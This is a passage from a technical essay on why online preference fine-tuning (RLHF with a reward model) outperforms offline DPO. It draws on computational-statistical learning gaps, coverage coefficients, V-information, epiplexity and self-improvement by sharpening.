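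A learner that may return a rule from outside the original class is doing improper learning. Here that saves time and costs samples. (Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation of the online advantage, that online training searches a smaller class of policies, is about the cost in samples.)

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the DNF example doesn't prove that a gap exists. The hardness result applies only to learners that must return a 3-term DNF formula, so another efficient learner might need only about n/ε examples. The n³/ε figure might also be too high, because the clauses overlap in ways the standard bound doesn't account for.

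### Problems with a proven gap

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove a gap for an artificial problem, assuming that one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation scrambles a string of bits in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In their hard case, each example contains a scrambled copy of the same n-bit secret and a random n-bit string. The label is 1 if the secret has an odd number of 1s in the positions where the random string has a 1, and 0 otherwise.

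One example determines the secret, because no two secrets have the same scrambled copy, but finding the secret from one example requires reversing the scrambling. With about n examples, where n is the number of bits in the secret, a learner can work it out from the strings and labels instead. Suppose the secret has three bits, and the strings 110, 011 and 001 all have the label 1. The third string shows that the third bit is 1. The second string then shows that the second bit is 0, and the first string shows that the first bit is 1, so the secret is 101. For an n-bit secret, this elimination takes about n³ steps, compared with 2ⁿ for trying every secret.

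Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, found a gap in a more natural problem. Each example has at most three of n possible features, much as a short search query has only a few of the words in English. Each feature present has a value of +1 or −1. A halfspace multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The labels may be noisy, and the learner can use any prediction rule but must get within ε of the best halfspace's error rate.

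| Number of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms | What a learner can do |
|---|---|
| n/ε² | Succeed with unlimited time, but not efficiently if Feige's assumption holds |
| n^1.499/ε² | Still not succeed efficiently, under a stronger assumption |
| n²/ε² | Succeed efficiently |
| n³/ε² | Succeed by storing the most common label for every possible example |

With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, the first row is a million examples and the third is 10 billion.

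Feige's 2002 assumption is about formulas made of random three-part clauses. With enough clauses per variable, such a formula is almost always far from satisfiable, and Feige assumed that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell these formulas from nearly satisfiable ones. Daniely and colleagues turn each clause into a labelled example. If the formula is nearly satisfiable, some halfspace predicts about three-quarters of the labels correctly, whereas if the formula is random, the labels are random too, with even odds, and any learner is wrong about half the time on clauses it hasn't received. An efficient learner that needed few examples could therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart, contrary to the assumption. The proof fails if the learner receives most of the clauses, because it could then memorise their labels.

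*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) derives a gap between the number of examples needed to learn and the number needed to learn quickly. The proof relies on the hardness of NP problems, where earlier proofs needed cryptographic or similar assumptions. In the construction, which resembles a formal Sudoku, every useful example names the same puzzle and reveals one bit of an encoded version of its solution. A learner with time to solve the puzzle needs only one such example, while about n examples reveal so much of its solution that the learner doesn't have to solve the puzzle. If the puzzles take exponential time to solve, then for some constant δ, learning from δn examples also takes exponential time, but learning from a constant multiple of that number is fast.

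### Comparing pairs

Preference data looked like a natural candidate for such a gap. Suppose there are n fixed items, each label records which of two items somebody preferred, and the learner wants the ranking that agrees with the most labels. About n log n/ε² labels are enough, but checking every ranking takes n! steps, or 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 items. Storing a separate answer for every pair is fast but needs about n²/ε² labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues listed this problem among their conjectured gaps.

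They also cited a new algorithm by Hazan and colleagues that nearly closed the gap. It needs only about n log³n/ε² labels and runs in polynomial time, though more slowly than storing every pair. Daniely and colleagues extended the result to all halfspaces over examples with at most two features. A comparison of summaries A and B is such an example, with +1 for B and −1 for A. If the halfspace's weights are the rewards, it predicts B whenever r(B) − r(A) is positive. Large gaps in the number of samples appear only with three or more features.

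The classical problem most similar to fitting a reward model is learning one hidden score per item from noisy comparisons, and it has no large gap. This is a weak reason to doubt the Sudoku explanation, because a reward model has to score texts that nobody has compared, using features inside a large network. Fitting such a network could be hard in ways that ranking a fixed list is not. None of these theorems establishes whether preference fine-tuning has a gap.

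### Why self-labelled samples cannot close a gap

Even if preference fine-tuning has a gap, imputed labels cannot close it. In the theorems, the extra labels come from applying the true rule to new cases. Similarly, the extra clues in a Sudoku come from someone who has the solution, and a solver without it would have to work them out.

Suppose a theorem rules out efficient learning from m labels, and a procedure fits a reward model to those labels, samples a million completions, imputes their labels and trains a policy on the results. If every step is efficient, the whole procedure is an efficient algorithm whose only labels are the original m, so the theorem implies that it fails. If the procedure does work, then m labels were enough for efficient learning, and there was no gap at that sample size.

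The hardness proofs themselves use self-made labels. To show that a few examples aren't enough in the secret-string problem, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine an attacker who has only the scrambled secret. The attacker invents random strings, guesses their labels and gives them to a hypothetical efficient learner. The chance that all m guesses are right is 1 in 2^m. If the learner needed only ten examples, about a thousand attempts would produce a correct set, and the attacker could use the learner to break the scrambling. With 100 examples, the attacker would need about 10^30 attempts, so the proof no longer rules out an efficient learner. Blanc and colleagues also guess labels in their proof, with a similar exponential increase in computation.

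A reward model's labels are much better than guesses only because the model has already learned something from the m labels. If it labels new pairs reliably, the problem of predicting preferences is already solved.

This argument applies to efficient algorithms in general, and offline DPO is only one of them. It runs gradient descent on a particular loss, often for a single pass through the data, and nothing guarantees that it makes the best use of the labels. A longer procedure can beat it with the same labels, much as people solve a Sudoku faster by pencilling in numbers they have already deduced. The pencilled numbers follow from the clues, but they save the solver from deducing them again. Imputed labels might work in the same way, by turning what the reward model has extracted into examples from which gradient descent can easily train a policy. (Whether this counts as gaining information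 depends on whether the definition of information takes the learner's limits into account.)

Xu and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal that offline training is a harder optimisation problem with more local minima, which are settings of the network that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues reply that their online and offline runs used the same loss and the same number of pairs, so it is unclear why the online runs would be easier to optimise.

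This reply isn't decisive, because the same loss formula applied to different pairs gives a different function of the network's weights, which may be easier to minimise. Tang and colleagues also got worse policies when they trained on the same pairs in a different order, so the path that training takes can matter even if the data don't change.

### What on-policy sampling computes

Sampling adds no labels, but it performs a computation that RLHF needs. A reward model can rank two summaries but can't generate one. Turning its scores into the best policy requires the normalizing constant Z(x), a sum over all possible completions that has far too many terms to compute exactly.

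Sampling replaces this sum with an average, since

Z(x) = the average, over completions y drawn from π_ref, of exp(r(x, y) / β)

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes one way to use this, a sampler that draws completions from the reference policy and averages exp(r/β) to estimate Z(x). The sampler then draws more completions and keeps each with probability proportional to exp(r/β).

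Suppose again that the reference policy writes B 10% of the time, A 10% and C 80%, and that exp(r/β) is 4, 2 and 1 respectively. The average of exp(r/β) is then 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the sampler keeps every B, half of the As and a quarter of the Cs, it keeps 35% of all draws. The kept draws are 2/7 B, 1/7 A and 4/7 C, exactly the same proportions as under the best policy. The sampler scores only the completions it draws, and it needs about 2.9 draws for each one it keeps.

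PPO and online DPO instead use their samples to update the policy's weights, so the trained policy can write good summaries without rejecting most of its drafts. They still approximate the same kind of target, the best policy for a given reward.

DPO doesn't need this computation, because Z(x) cancels from its loss. On-policy sampling is therefore extra computation that comes with using a reward model, and it can't explain by itself why online training performs better. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the reward model makes better use of the labels than DPO does.

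### How the starting model sets the cost

The 2.9 draws in the example match the largest ratio between the best policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, since the best policy writes B 28.6% of the time and the reference policy 10%. Foster and colleagues call this ratio the coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

This coefficient concerns only the best policy, whereas Song and colleagues' global coverage applies to every possible policy. It is roughly the number of drafts the starting model has to generate to get a good one.

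Suppose only one summary of the beach post is good, with a reward of 1, while all the others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.05. If the reference policy writes the good summary once in a thousand attempts, C is about 1,000. If it writes it once in a million, C is just under a million. The KL penalty keeps C from exceeding exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. With β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000. The best policy then writes the one-in-a-million summary only 2% of the time, because writing it more often would raise the KL penalty by more than it raised the expected reward.

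Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this computation in the worst case. They study policies whose log-ratio to the reference policy is a weighted sum of d features of the completion, as when developers freeze every layer of a network except the last. They count the samples an algorithm draws and the reward queries it makes. Roughly speaking, when d is large enough, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with C or exponentially with 1/β, whichever is smaller, unless it queries the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible completions.

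In the hard case behind the proof, a single hidden completion has a high reward. The algorithm may sample from any policy in the family, but no policy is likely to write that completion unless its weights are already nearly right. The algorithm can therefore either search through exponentially many settings of the weights or keep drawing from the reference policy until the completion appears. On-policy sampling doesn't avoid this computation, although it may need much less on tasks where partly good answers earn partial reward and so indicate how to improve the policy.

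The number of reward labels doesn't have to depend on coverage. The XPO algorithm needs only about d²/ε² labels even if the starting model is poor, but nobody has shown how to compute its updates efficiently. Online DPO has simple updates, but in the worst case it needs about as many labels as samples, because it has to find a good answer by chance.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few labels, and its running time grows only polynomially with C. It draws many pairs from the reference policy and obtains rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. Unlabelled samples therefore save labels here by identifying which pairs are worth labelling. Foster and colleagues assume that fresh rewards are available for these pairs, but imputed labels don't provide any.

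The computation is still necessary even if the exact reward is known from the start. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that an algorithm that can score only finished texts needs time that depends on coverage. A value function, which estimates how well an unfinished text is likely to turn out, can remove this dependence.

Suppose a good answer has 50 tokens, the reference policy picks the right token half the time at each step, and one wrong token spoils the answer. Sampling whole answers until one is good takes about 2^50 attempts, or 10^15. With an exact value function, each mistake could be detected immediately, so a good answer would take an average of two attempts per token, or about 100 tokens in all. Foster and colleagues prove a similar saving for their linear policies under an extra assumption about what the policy can represent. Computing an exact value function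 by soft value iteration is impractical. PPO instead uses a network that approximately predicts future reward.

Poor coverage can make the result worse as well as slower to compute. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that if the reward model has errors, coverage limits how good an answer any method can be sure of choosing from the starting model's samples.

These bounds concern worst cases and simple policies, so we can't use them to predict how much compute it takes to train a particular language model. But they are consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that on-policy samples helped Llama-3 and slightly harmed the much weaker Phi-2.

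### Nearly three times as many prompts

Swamy and colleagues tested the Sudoku explanation. They reasoned that if redundant samples make training easier, more of them should produce a better policy. They took more posts from the dataset used to train the starting model to imitate human summaries, sampled summaries of those posts from the policy, and labeled them with the same reward model. This nearly tripled the training data for online DPO without adding any human preferences. The win rates are averages over three training runs.

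| Policy | Original prompts | Nearly three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, 1.4 billion parameters | 56.1% | 56.6% |
| Online DPO, 2.8 billion parameters | 60.8% | 61.2% |

Gains of 0.5 and 0.4 points are well within the noise of a win rate measured on 600 posts. Swamy and colleagues conclude that a computational benefit of redundant samples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but say they can't rule out some effect.

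The result is good evidence that online DPO wasn't short of imputed labels, but weaker evidence that the original run's imputed labels had no computational benefit. That run already had about 92,900 imputed pairs. If redundant samples help only up to some number, those pairs could already have provided the full benefit. Extra clues similarly help little in a Sudoku that is already easy, and the 3-CNF learner gains little from further examples once it has deleted nearly all its surplus clauses.

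The added samples came from new posts, but the same initial policy wrote them all before training began. Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it matters whether samples come from the policy as it changes, which tripling the number of early samples doesn't test. The reward model could also have limited the gains. If the policy had already learned most of what it could from the reward model's scores, more scores wouldn't help, even if the first batch had.

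A more informative test would keep the human comparisons and the reward model fixed and vary the number of imputed pairs from a few hundred to 92,900, with the same number of gradient steps each time. If the win rate rose steeply and then levelled off, the original samples were computationally useful. If a few hundred pairs were nearly as good as 92,900, the evidence against the Sudoku explanation would be much stronger than it is now.

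## Can computation turn unusable information into usable information?

Computation can make information usable to a limited learner that couldn't otherwise extract it, and two recent definitions of information count this as a gain. These definitions don't contradict the data processing inequality, because mutual information measures what someone with unlimited computing power could learn from the data. A policy trained by gradient descent learns with much less computing power, so imputed labels might help it even though the human labels already imply them.

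### Pseudorandom numbers

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits, such as a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, since the seed determines all of it. Someone who has seen the first thousand bits could try every seed, find the one that fits and predict the rest. But there are about 10^77 seeds, so nobody can do this in practice.

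Cryptographers call a generator secure if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that, to any efficient observer, such output has nearly as much entropy as it has bits. A deterministic program has then raised the entropy from about 256 bits to about a million, as far as that observer is concerned. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.)

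This kind of increase is useless for learning because it only makes the string harder to predict. But it shows how much the two kinds of observer can differ. The efficient observer could predict the whole string if told the seed, while an observer with unlimited time could work out the seed without being told.

### Predictive V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family of predictors, V. Each predictor f takes some data x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible value y of the target. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

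H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Strictly, it is the value that the family can approach, even if no single predictor attains it. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see X. The difference is the predictive V-information:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require that the predictors be able to ignore X, so that seeing X never makes predictions worse and V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed size, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

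V-information can depend on direction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input provides much more usable information about its output than the output does about the input. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is difficult to estimate for high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues prove that for typical families of predictors, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

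### The product of two signs

Suppose people approve of a summary exactly when its tone matches the post's. Let S₁ be +1 for a casual post and −1 for a formal one, and let S₂ be the same for the summary. Approval is then the product Y = S₁ · S₂. Assume the two signs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. A linear predictor converts a weighted sum of the signs into a probability of approval, σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + b).

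| Post | Summary | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Casual | +1 | b + w₁ + w₂ |
| Formal | Formal | +1 | b − w₁ − w₂ |
| Casual | Formal | −1 | b + w₁ − w₂ |
| Formal | Casual | −1 | b − w₁ + w₂ |

No choice of weights helps. Whatever w₁ and w₂ add to the score in one matching case, they subtract in the other, and the logarithmic loss rises more in the case they make worse than it falls in the case they improve. The same is true of the two mismatched cases. Changing b lowers the loss for one pair of cases and raises it for the other. The best linear predictor therefore sets w₁, w₂ and b to zero and predicts 50% every time. Its loss is 1 bit per summary, the same as with neither sign as input, so the V-information is 0 bits.

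If the predictor also receives the product S₁ · S₂ as a third input, a weight of 5 on that input gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, for a log loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like, so the V-information is now 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit with or without the third input, because the two signs determine their product.

*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature computed from the data can raise V-information by making existing information easier to use. The data processing inequality still holds because the feature contains no new information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example.

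The size of the gain depends on the predictor family. A predictor that can multiply its inputs already gets the full bit from the two signs, so the product adds nothing. Language models can learn to multiply two signs. The example therefore shows that processing can help a restricted learner, but leaves open whether a policy trained on preferences is restricted in a way that matters.

### Epiplexity

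V-information limits what a predictor may compute, but it doesn't count the work needed to find the best predictor in the family. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* objects that this predictor could take unlimited data and computation to train. It proposes epiplexity, which measures how much structure a model learns when a single time limit covers both training and prediction.

The definition looks for the shortest overall description of a dataset X. Among programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, choose the one that minimises

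|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The chosen program's length is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random.

A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little entropy and little epiplexity. A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best available program is a very short one that assigns every string the same probability. The same is true of a secure pseudorandom string. Ordinary text has both, since a model can keep learning patterns in it without ever predicting it perfectly.

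Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. The simplest estimate takes the network's loss on each new piece of data during training, subtracts the loss the finished network would have on it, and adds up the differences. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the losses on five successive tokens are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the finished network would lose 3 bits on each, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 bits. The estimate is small if the loss drops at once or never drops.

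This estimate relies on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method trains a second network on text from the first and adds up the KL divergences between them, but it usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The heuristic estimates were typically several times larger than the rigorous ones, although both methods ranked datasets similarly.

#### Creating structure with a simple rule

The paper's clearest demonstration uses cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Language models learned to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state. The paper estimated entropy and epiplexity for 100 million tokens of these final states under three rules.

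Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Rule 30's output appeared random to the models, which made no progress, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was negligible. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models received more computation, and epiplexity was high. Although the three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, computation created substantial learnable structure only with rule 54.

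In another experiment, the models saw a starting row of 32 cells with up to five cells hidden, and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the models were testing every way of filling in the hidden cells, of which there are 32 when h is 5. Epiplexity also rose as the models had to infer more cells. The program that generated the data never had to infer anything, so the models learned a procedure that the program didn't contain.

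#### What epiplexity leaves out

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whatever that structure is about. According to the paper, higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. For example, learning the rich patterns of rule 54 won't help a model choose between two summaries of the beach post.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) note in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks was still largely untested. They trained small language models on five kinds of text, including scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to have higher average accuracy on seven unrelated tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but it is based on only five data points.

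They also selected training data to raise epiplexity. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this data averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. In another experiment, they rewarded a text generator for raising the epiplexity of a second model's training data, without any outside check on the text, and the second model's scores on language tasks improved. None of these tasks measured how well a model learns what people prefer.

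### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, is the best-known case of knowledge that comes from computation. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and the rules determined who won. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also short, yet AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters and play better than any person.

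Shannon information can't account for what AlphaZero learned. The rules already determine the best move in every position, and a short program called minimax could find it by examining every possible continuation. Someone who knew the rules and had unlimited time would therefore have no uncertainty left. But minimax takes time exponential in the size of the board, so a real player has to learn openings, tactics and the values of pieces instead. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* attributes this knowledge to the computation itself. Something similar may be possible with text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model trained by self-play without any natural data can learn structure that helps it predict natural data.

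In RLHF with imputed labels, the reward model takes the place of the rules in chess. The policy can discover a lot about which summaries score well, including things nobody could have read from the reward model's weights. But the reward model can be wrong about what people like, unlike the rules of chess, which define who won. In the earlier one-bit example, even a perfect search for high scores would leave an 18% chance of producing summaries for the wrong taste.

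### Do imputed labels make preferences more usable?

The data row for the beach post records that somebody preferred summary B to summary A. It also implies something about other summaries, such as one that mentions both the girl and the man's nerves, but a learner has to work out what. DPO does this only indirectly, because its loss doesn't include the probabilities of other summaries.

A reward model fitted to the same rows can score two summaries that the policy is likely to write. The scores turn what the labels imply about those summaries into a preference pair, which is the form of data the DPO loss takes. This resembles supplying the product of the two signs.

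Two experimental results give some support to the idea that the form of the data matters as well as the information in it. Imputed labels improved Swamy and colleagues' policy even after it had trained on all the human labels, while accurate labels on a much better policy's answers hardly helped Tang and colleagues' starting model. Both results could also have other explanations, such as how well the data covers what the policy writes.

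The comparison with V-information is only an analogy, because these experiments measured win rates, not usable information. Measuring usable information would require choosing a target, and the obvious choice is people's preferences between the two answers in each pair in the dataset. Tang and colleagues found that their offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of those pairs correctly, while their online policies did no better than chance. A predictor that is right 60% of the time, and assigns its choices a probability of 60%, gains 0.03 bits per pair. At 70% it gains 0.12 bits, and at chance it gains nothing. By this measure, online training reduced the usable information about preferences even though it improved the answers.

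A better target would be people's choices between summaries the current policy writes. Measuring that would require new labels, but only for testing.

The chess experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* doesn't explain why Tang and colleagues' policies got worse when they trained on the same pairs in a different order. Tang and colleagues changed the order of the examples, whereas the chess experiment changed the order within each example. It compared models trained on games with the final board written either before or after the moves. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first models were better at judging who was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles.

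### Improving without any outside signal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study training that uses no labels and no separate reward model. They accept that such training can't create information that the model lacks. Their explanation of why it can still work, which they call sharpening, is that a model often contains good answers that are hard to find. Training stores the results of a search for them in the model's weights, so the model doesn't have to repeat the search for every question.

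The theory uses the model's own log-probability for a whole answer as the reward. The model can easily compute this for a given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case.

Suppose a model solving a maths problem has a 60% chance of starting by adding and a 40% chance of starting by multiplying. Adding leads to one of three wrong answers, all equally likely, while multiplying always leads to the right one. The right solution therefore has a probability of 40% and each wrong one 20%. But greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, starts by adding and gets the problem wrong.

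If the model writes ten solutions and keeps the one with the highest overall probability, it finds the right one 99.4% of the time. Training it to imitate the solutions it keeps can then make it usually get the right solution on its first attempt, without anyone giving it information about mathematics.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a reinforcement learning version with the usual KL penalty. Its best policy raises each original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the right solution's probability rises from 40% to 57% when β is 1, and to 99.9% when β is 0.1.

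#### Conditions for sharpening

Sharpening helps only if the model's most probable answers are also good. If one of the wrong solutions had the 40% probability, the same procedure would make the model almost always wrong.

The starting model also has to write its most probable answer often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this by taking the average of 1 divided by that answer's probability. In the example, this average is 2.5. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to this average for any method that learns only by sampling answers and checking their probabilities. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this growth, but only for policies with a suitably simple structure.

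The network must also be able to represent the sharpened policy. For the reinforcement learning version, the proofs require a clear gap in probability between the most probable answer and the next, because otherwise their rewards are almost equal.

#### Experiments

Huang and colleagues first tested the search without any training. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable. In every combination of model and task, this beat drawing a single answer at random. It also beat greedy decoding in many combinations, though not all.

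They then trained two models on the answers they had kept. The table shows how much accuracy improved relative to greedy decoding with the original model, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Task | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (difficult maths problems) | 19.2% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logical reasoning) | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 1.8% |

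These figures probably overstate what to expect elsewhere. Huang and colleagues chose combinations in which the search had already worked particularly well, and they report the best checkpoint from each training run. If they picked checkpoints by accuracy, they used the correct answers to do so, which added a little outside information. Mistral-7B got much worse at first and spent about 90% of its training recovering.

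The search failed with some models because they were too weak for their probabilities to be a good guide to correctness. In other cases, it failed because the most probable answers were short and left out the reasoning needed to solve the problem, which is why GPT-3.5 did worse on school arithmetic.

#### Why self-play levels off

Once a model usually gives its most probable answer first, further sharpening changes little. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ambitious loop in which one model invents tasks, solves them and judges the solutions. It cites earlier systems of this kind that improved at first and then declined, and one that tended to invent trivial tasks, such as a program that returns its input unchanged.

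Liu and colleagues measured epiplexity in a self-play coding task and argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round provides more structure for the model to learn. A fixed set of weights can't supply new Shannon information, but inventing a problem is often easier than solving it, so the model can generate tasks from which it still has something to learn. It has nothing left to learn from tasks that are too easy, and tasks that are too hard look like noise. They recommend giving the model more capacity as the loop continues and letting it seek information from outside, because a fixed source eventually runs out.

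### The classical reply

None of this increases what the labels reveal about people's preferences. A restricted predictor can never do better than the best unrestricted one, so H_V(Y | X) is at least H(Y | X). As long as the family can state the correct odds for Y before seeing any data, V-information therefore can't exceed mutual information. If t(D) is any processed version of the dataset, then

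I_V(t(D) → θ) ≤ I(t(D); θ) ≤ I(D; θ)

Processing can raise the usable information towards the Shannon limit but never past it. That limit was one bit in the example with two signs and 0.53 bits in the example with one human label, where no set of imputed labels could make more than 0.53 bits usable.

Li and colleagues go further and predict that a model will usually get worse if it trains on its own output without an outside signal. Sharpening is a counterexample if "worse" means less accurate, because it improves accuracy with a reward that comes from the model itself. But it doesn't contradict their inequality, which limits how much information the model's weights contain about the task, not how often its first answer is right. The model in the maths example already favoured the right solution before training, and training made it write that solution more often.

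## Is a reward easier to learn than the policy it implies?

A reward can be much easier to learn from human labels than the policy it implies, even though each determines the other. Swamy and colleagues think this is why online training performs better. They argue that labels are more useful for training a reward model because the reward is often easier to learn, and reinforcement learning can then find the policy without more labels. Unlike the Sudoku explanation, this one is statistical, since it concerns how many labels a learner needs.

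### The maze

Suppose the maze in Swamy and colleagues' example has 400 cells and a person compares routes through it. The person follows a short rule, which is that a good route reaches the goal and crosses no wall. If a reward model has to find the two features that matter among 1,000 yes-or-no features of a route, there are about 500,000 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 19 bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so a few dozen informative comparisons could be enough.

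A policy must specify one of four directions for each of the 400 cells, which takes up to 800 bits. A comparison between two 30-cell routes involves at most 60 of those cells, and it doesn't show which turn made the worse route worse.

Yet the map and the rule together already determine the right turns. Anyone who has the map and has learned the rule from the labels can compute all 400 directions by working backwards from the goal, without asking another question.

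### The hypothesis and its theorem

Swamy and colleagues suggest that summarisation resembles the maze. They call one function simpler than another if a shallower circuit, one with fewer sequential steps, can compute it. They treat the reward model as a verifier, which judges answers, and the policy as a generator, which produces them. Many problems in computer science seem to have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and a task with this property has a generation-verification gap.

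The classical argument for learning the simpler object is that a learner needs fewer examples when it has fewer functions to choose between. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of functions, so choosing between 500,000 rules takes relatively few. But this argument fails for Swamy and colleagues' own experiment, because their reward model and policy were copies of the same network and had almost the same set of functions available.

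The hypothesis therefore needs a second assumption, that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they could also represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues cite several possible reasons, including a tendency of gradient descent to find solutions with small weights, and don't commit to any of them. If both assumptions hold, fitting a reward model finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it. Online training then chooses only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training has to choose among all the policies the network can represent. (Swamy and colleagues classify the offline search as improper learning.)

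The paper proves a theorem about this restricted search. For any set of rewards R_sim, let Π(R_sim) be the set of policies that are optimal for them. RLHF with a reward model limited to R_sim then gives the same solutions as direct training limited to Π(R_sim). Like the paper's first equivalence theorem, this one assumes exact optimisation and replaces the reference policy with an entropy bonus. The policy network must be able to represent the optimal policy for every reward in R_sim, but it need not do so for more complicated rewards. This condition is weaker than requiring the reward and policy families to match.

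The proof again uses the fact that, for each prompt, a reward and its optimal policy's log-probabilities differ only by a constant. Each reward therefore fits the comparisons exactly as well as its optimal policy does, so the optimal policy for the best-fitting reward is also the best-fitting policy.

The argument holds even if the rewards in R_sim are not simple. The theorem can't establish that online training searches a small set, or that the search takes fewer labels. Both claims rest on the two assumptions. But the theorem does imply that offline training would do just as well if it could search only Π(R_sim). The only way Swamy and colleagues know to impose that restriction is to fit a reward model and then optimise it.

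### Why a policy has to predict the future

A reward and its best policy may not be equally hard to learn, even if every reward has one best policy and that policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Computing the reward from the policy only takes logarithms, but computing the policy from the reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem.

Suppose people judge a summary of the beach post only by whether it mentions the beach. A summary that mentions it has a reward of 2, any other summary has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The reference policy starts half of its summaries with "Advice" and half with "Nervous". It mentions the beach in 90% of the summaries that start with "Advice" and in 10% of those that start with "Nervous".

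The reward model has to learn one number, the 2 points for the beach. The best policy also has to account for what each opening leads to. The value of an opening is the logarithm of the average of e^reward over the reference policy's continuations. This is ln(0.9e² + 0.1) = 1.91 for "Advice" and ln(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49 for "Nervous". The best policy therefore starts with "Advice" 80% of the time, even though the first word itself earns no reward.

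The table splits each summary's implicit reward, or log-ratio, between the first word and the rest.

| Summary | First word | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advice …", mentions the beach | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| "Nervous …", mentions the beach | −0.94 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| "Advice …", no beach | 0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 |
| "Nervous …", no beach | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 |

The totals differ by exactly 2 between summaries with and without the beach, as they should. But a policy can produce these totals only if it has learned how the reference policy tends to continue from each opening. The same problem arises at every word of a 50-word summary.

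A policy computes its next-token probabilities from raw scores, which in reinforcement learning terms are a Q-function, an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each choice. Swamy and colleagues take this observation from a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper. They argue that treating the policy as a reward model doesn't let DPO avoid the difficulty of learning a generator, because DPO still fits a Q-function. Shi and colleagues call the extra difficulty the "curse of value function", and point out that the Q-function mixes the reward with the behavior of the reference policy.

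The 90% and the 10% in the example are the reference policy's habits, not facts about what people prefer, and anyone could measure them by sampling from that policy. Online training does its own sampling, but DPO draws no samples, so it has to use up human labels to learn them.

### Do small reward models do as well as large ones?

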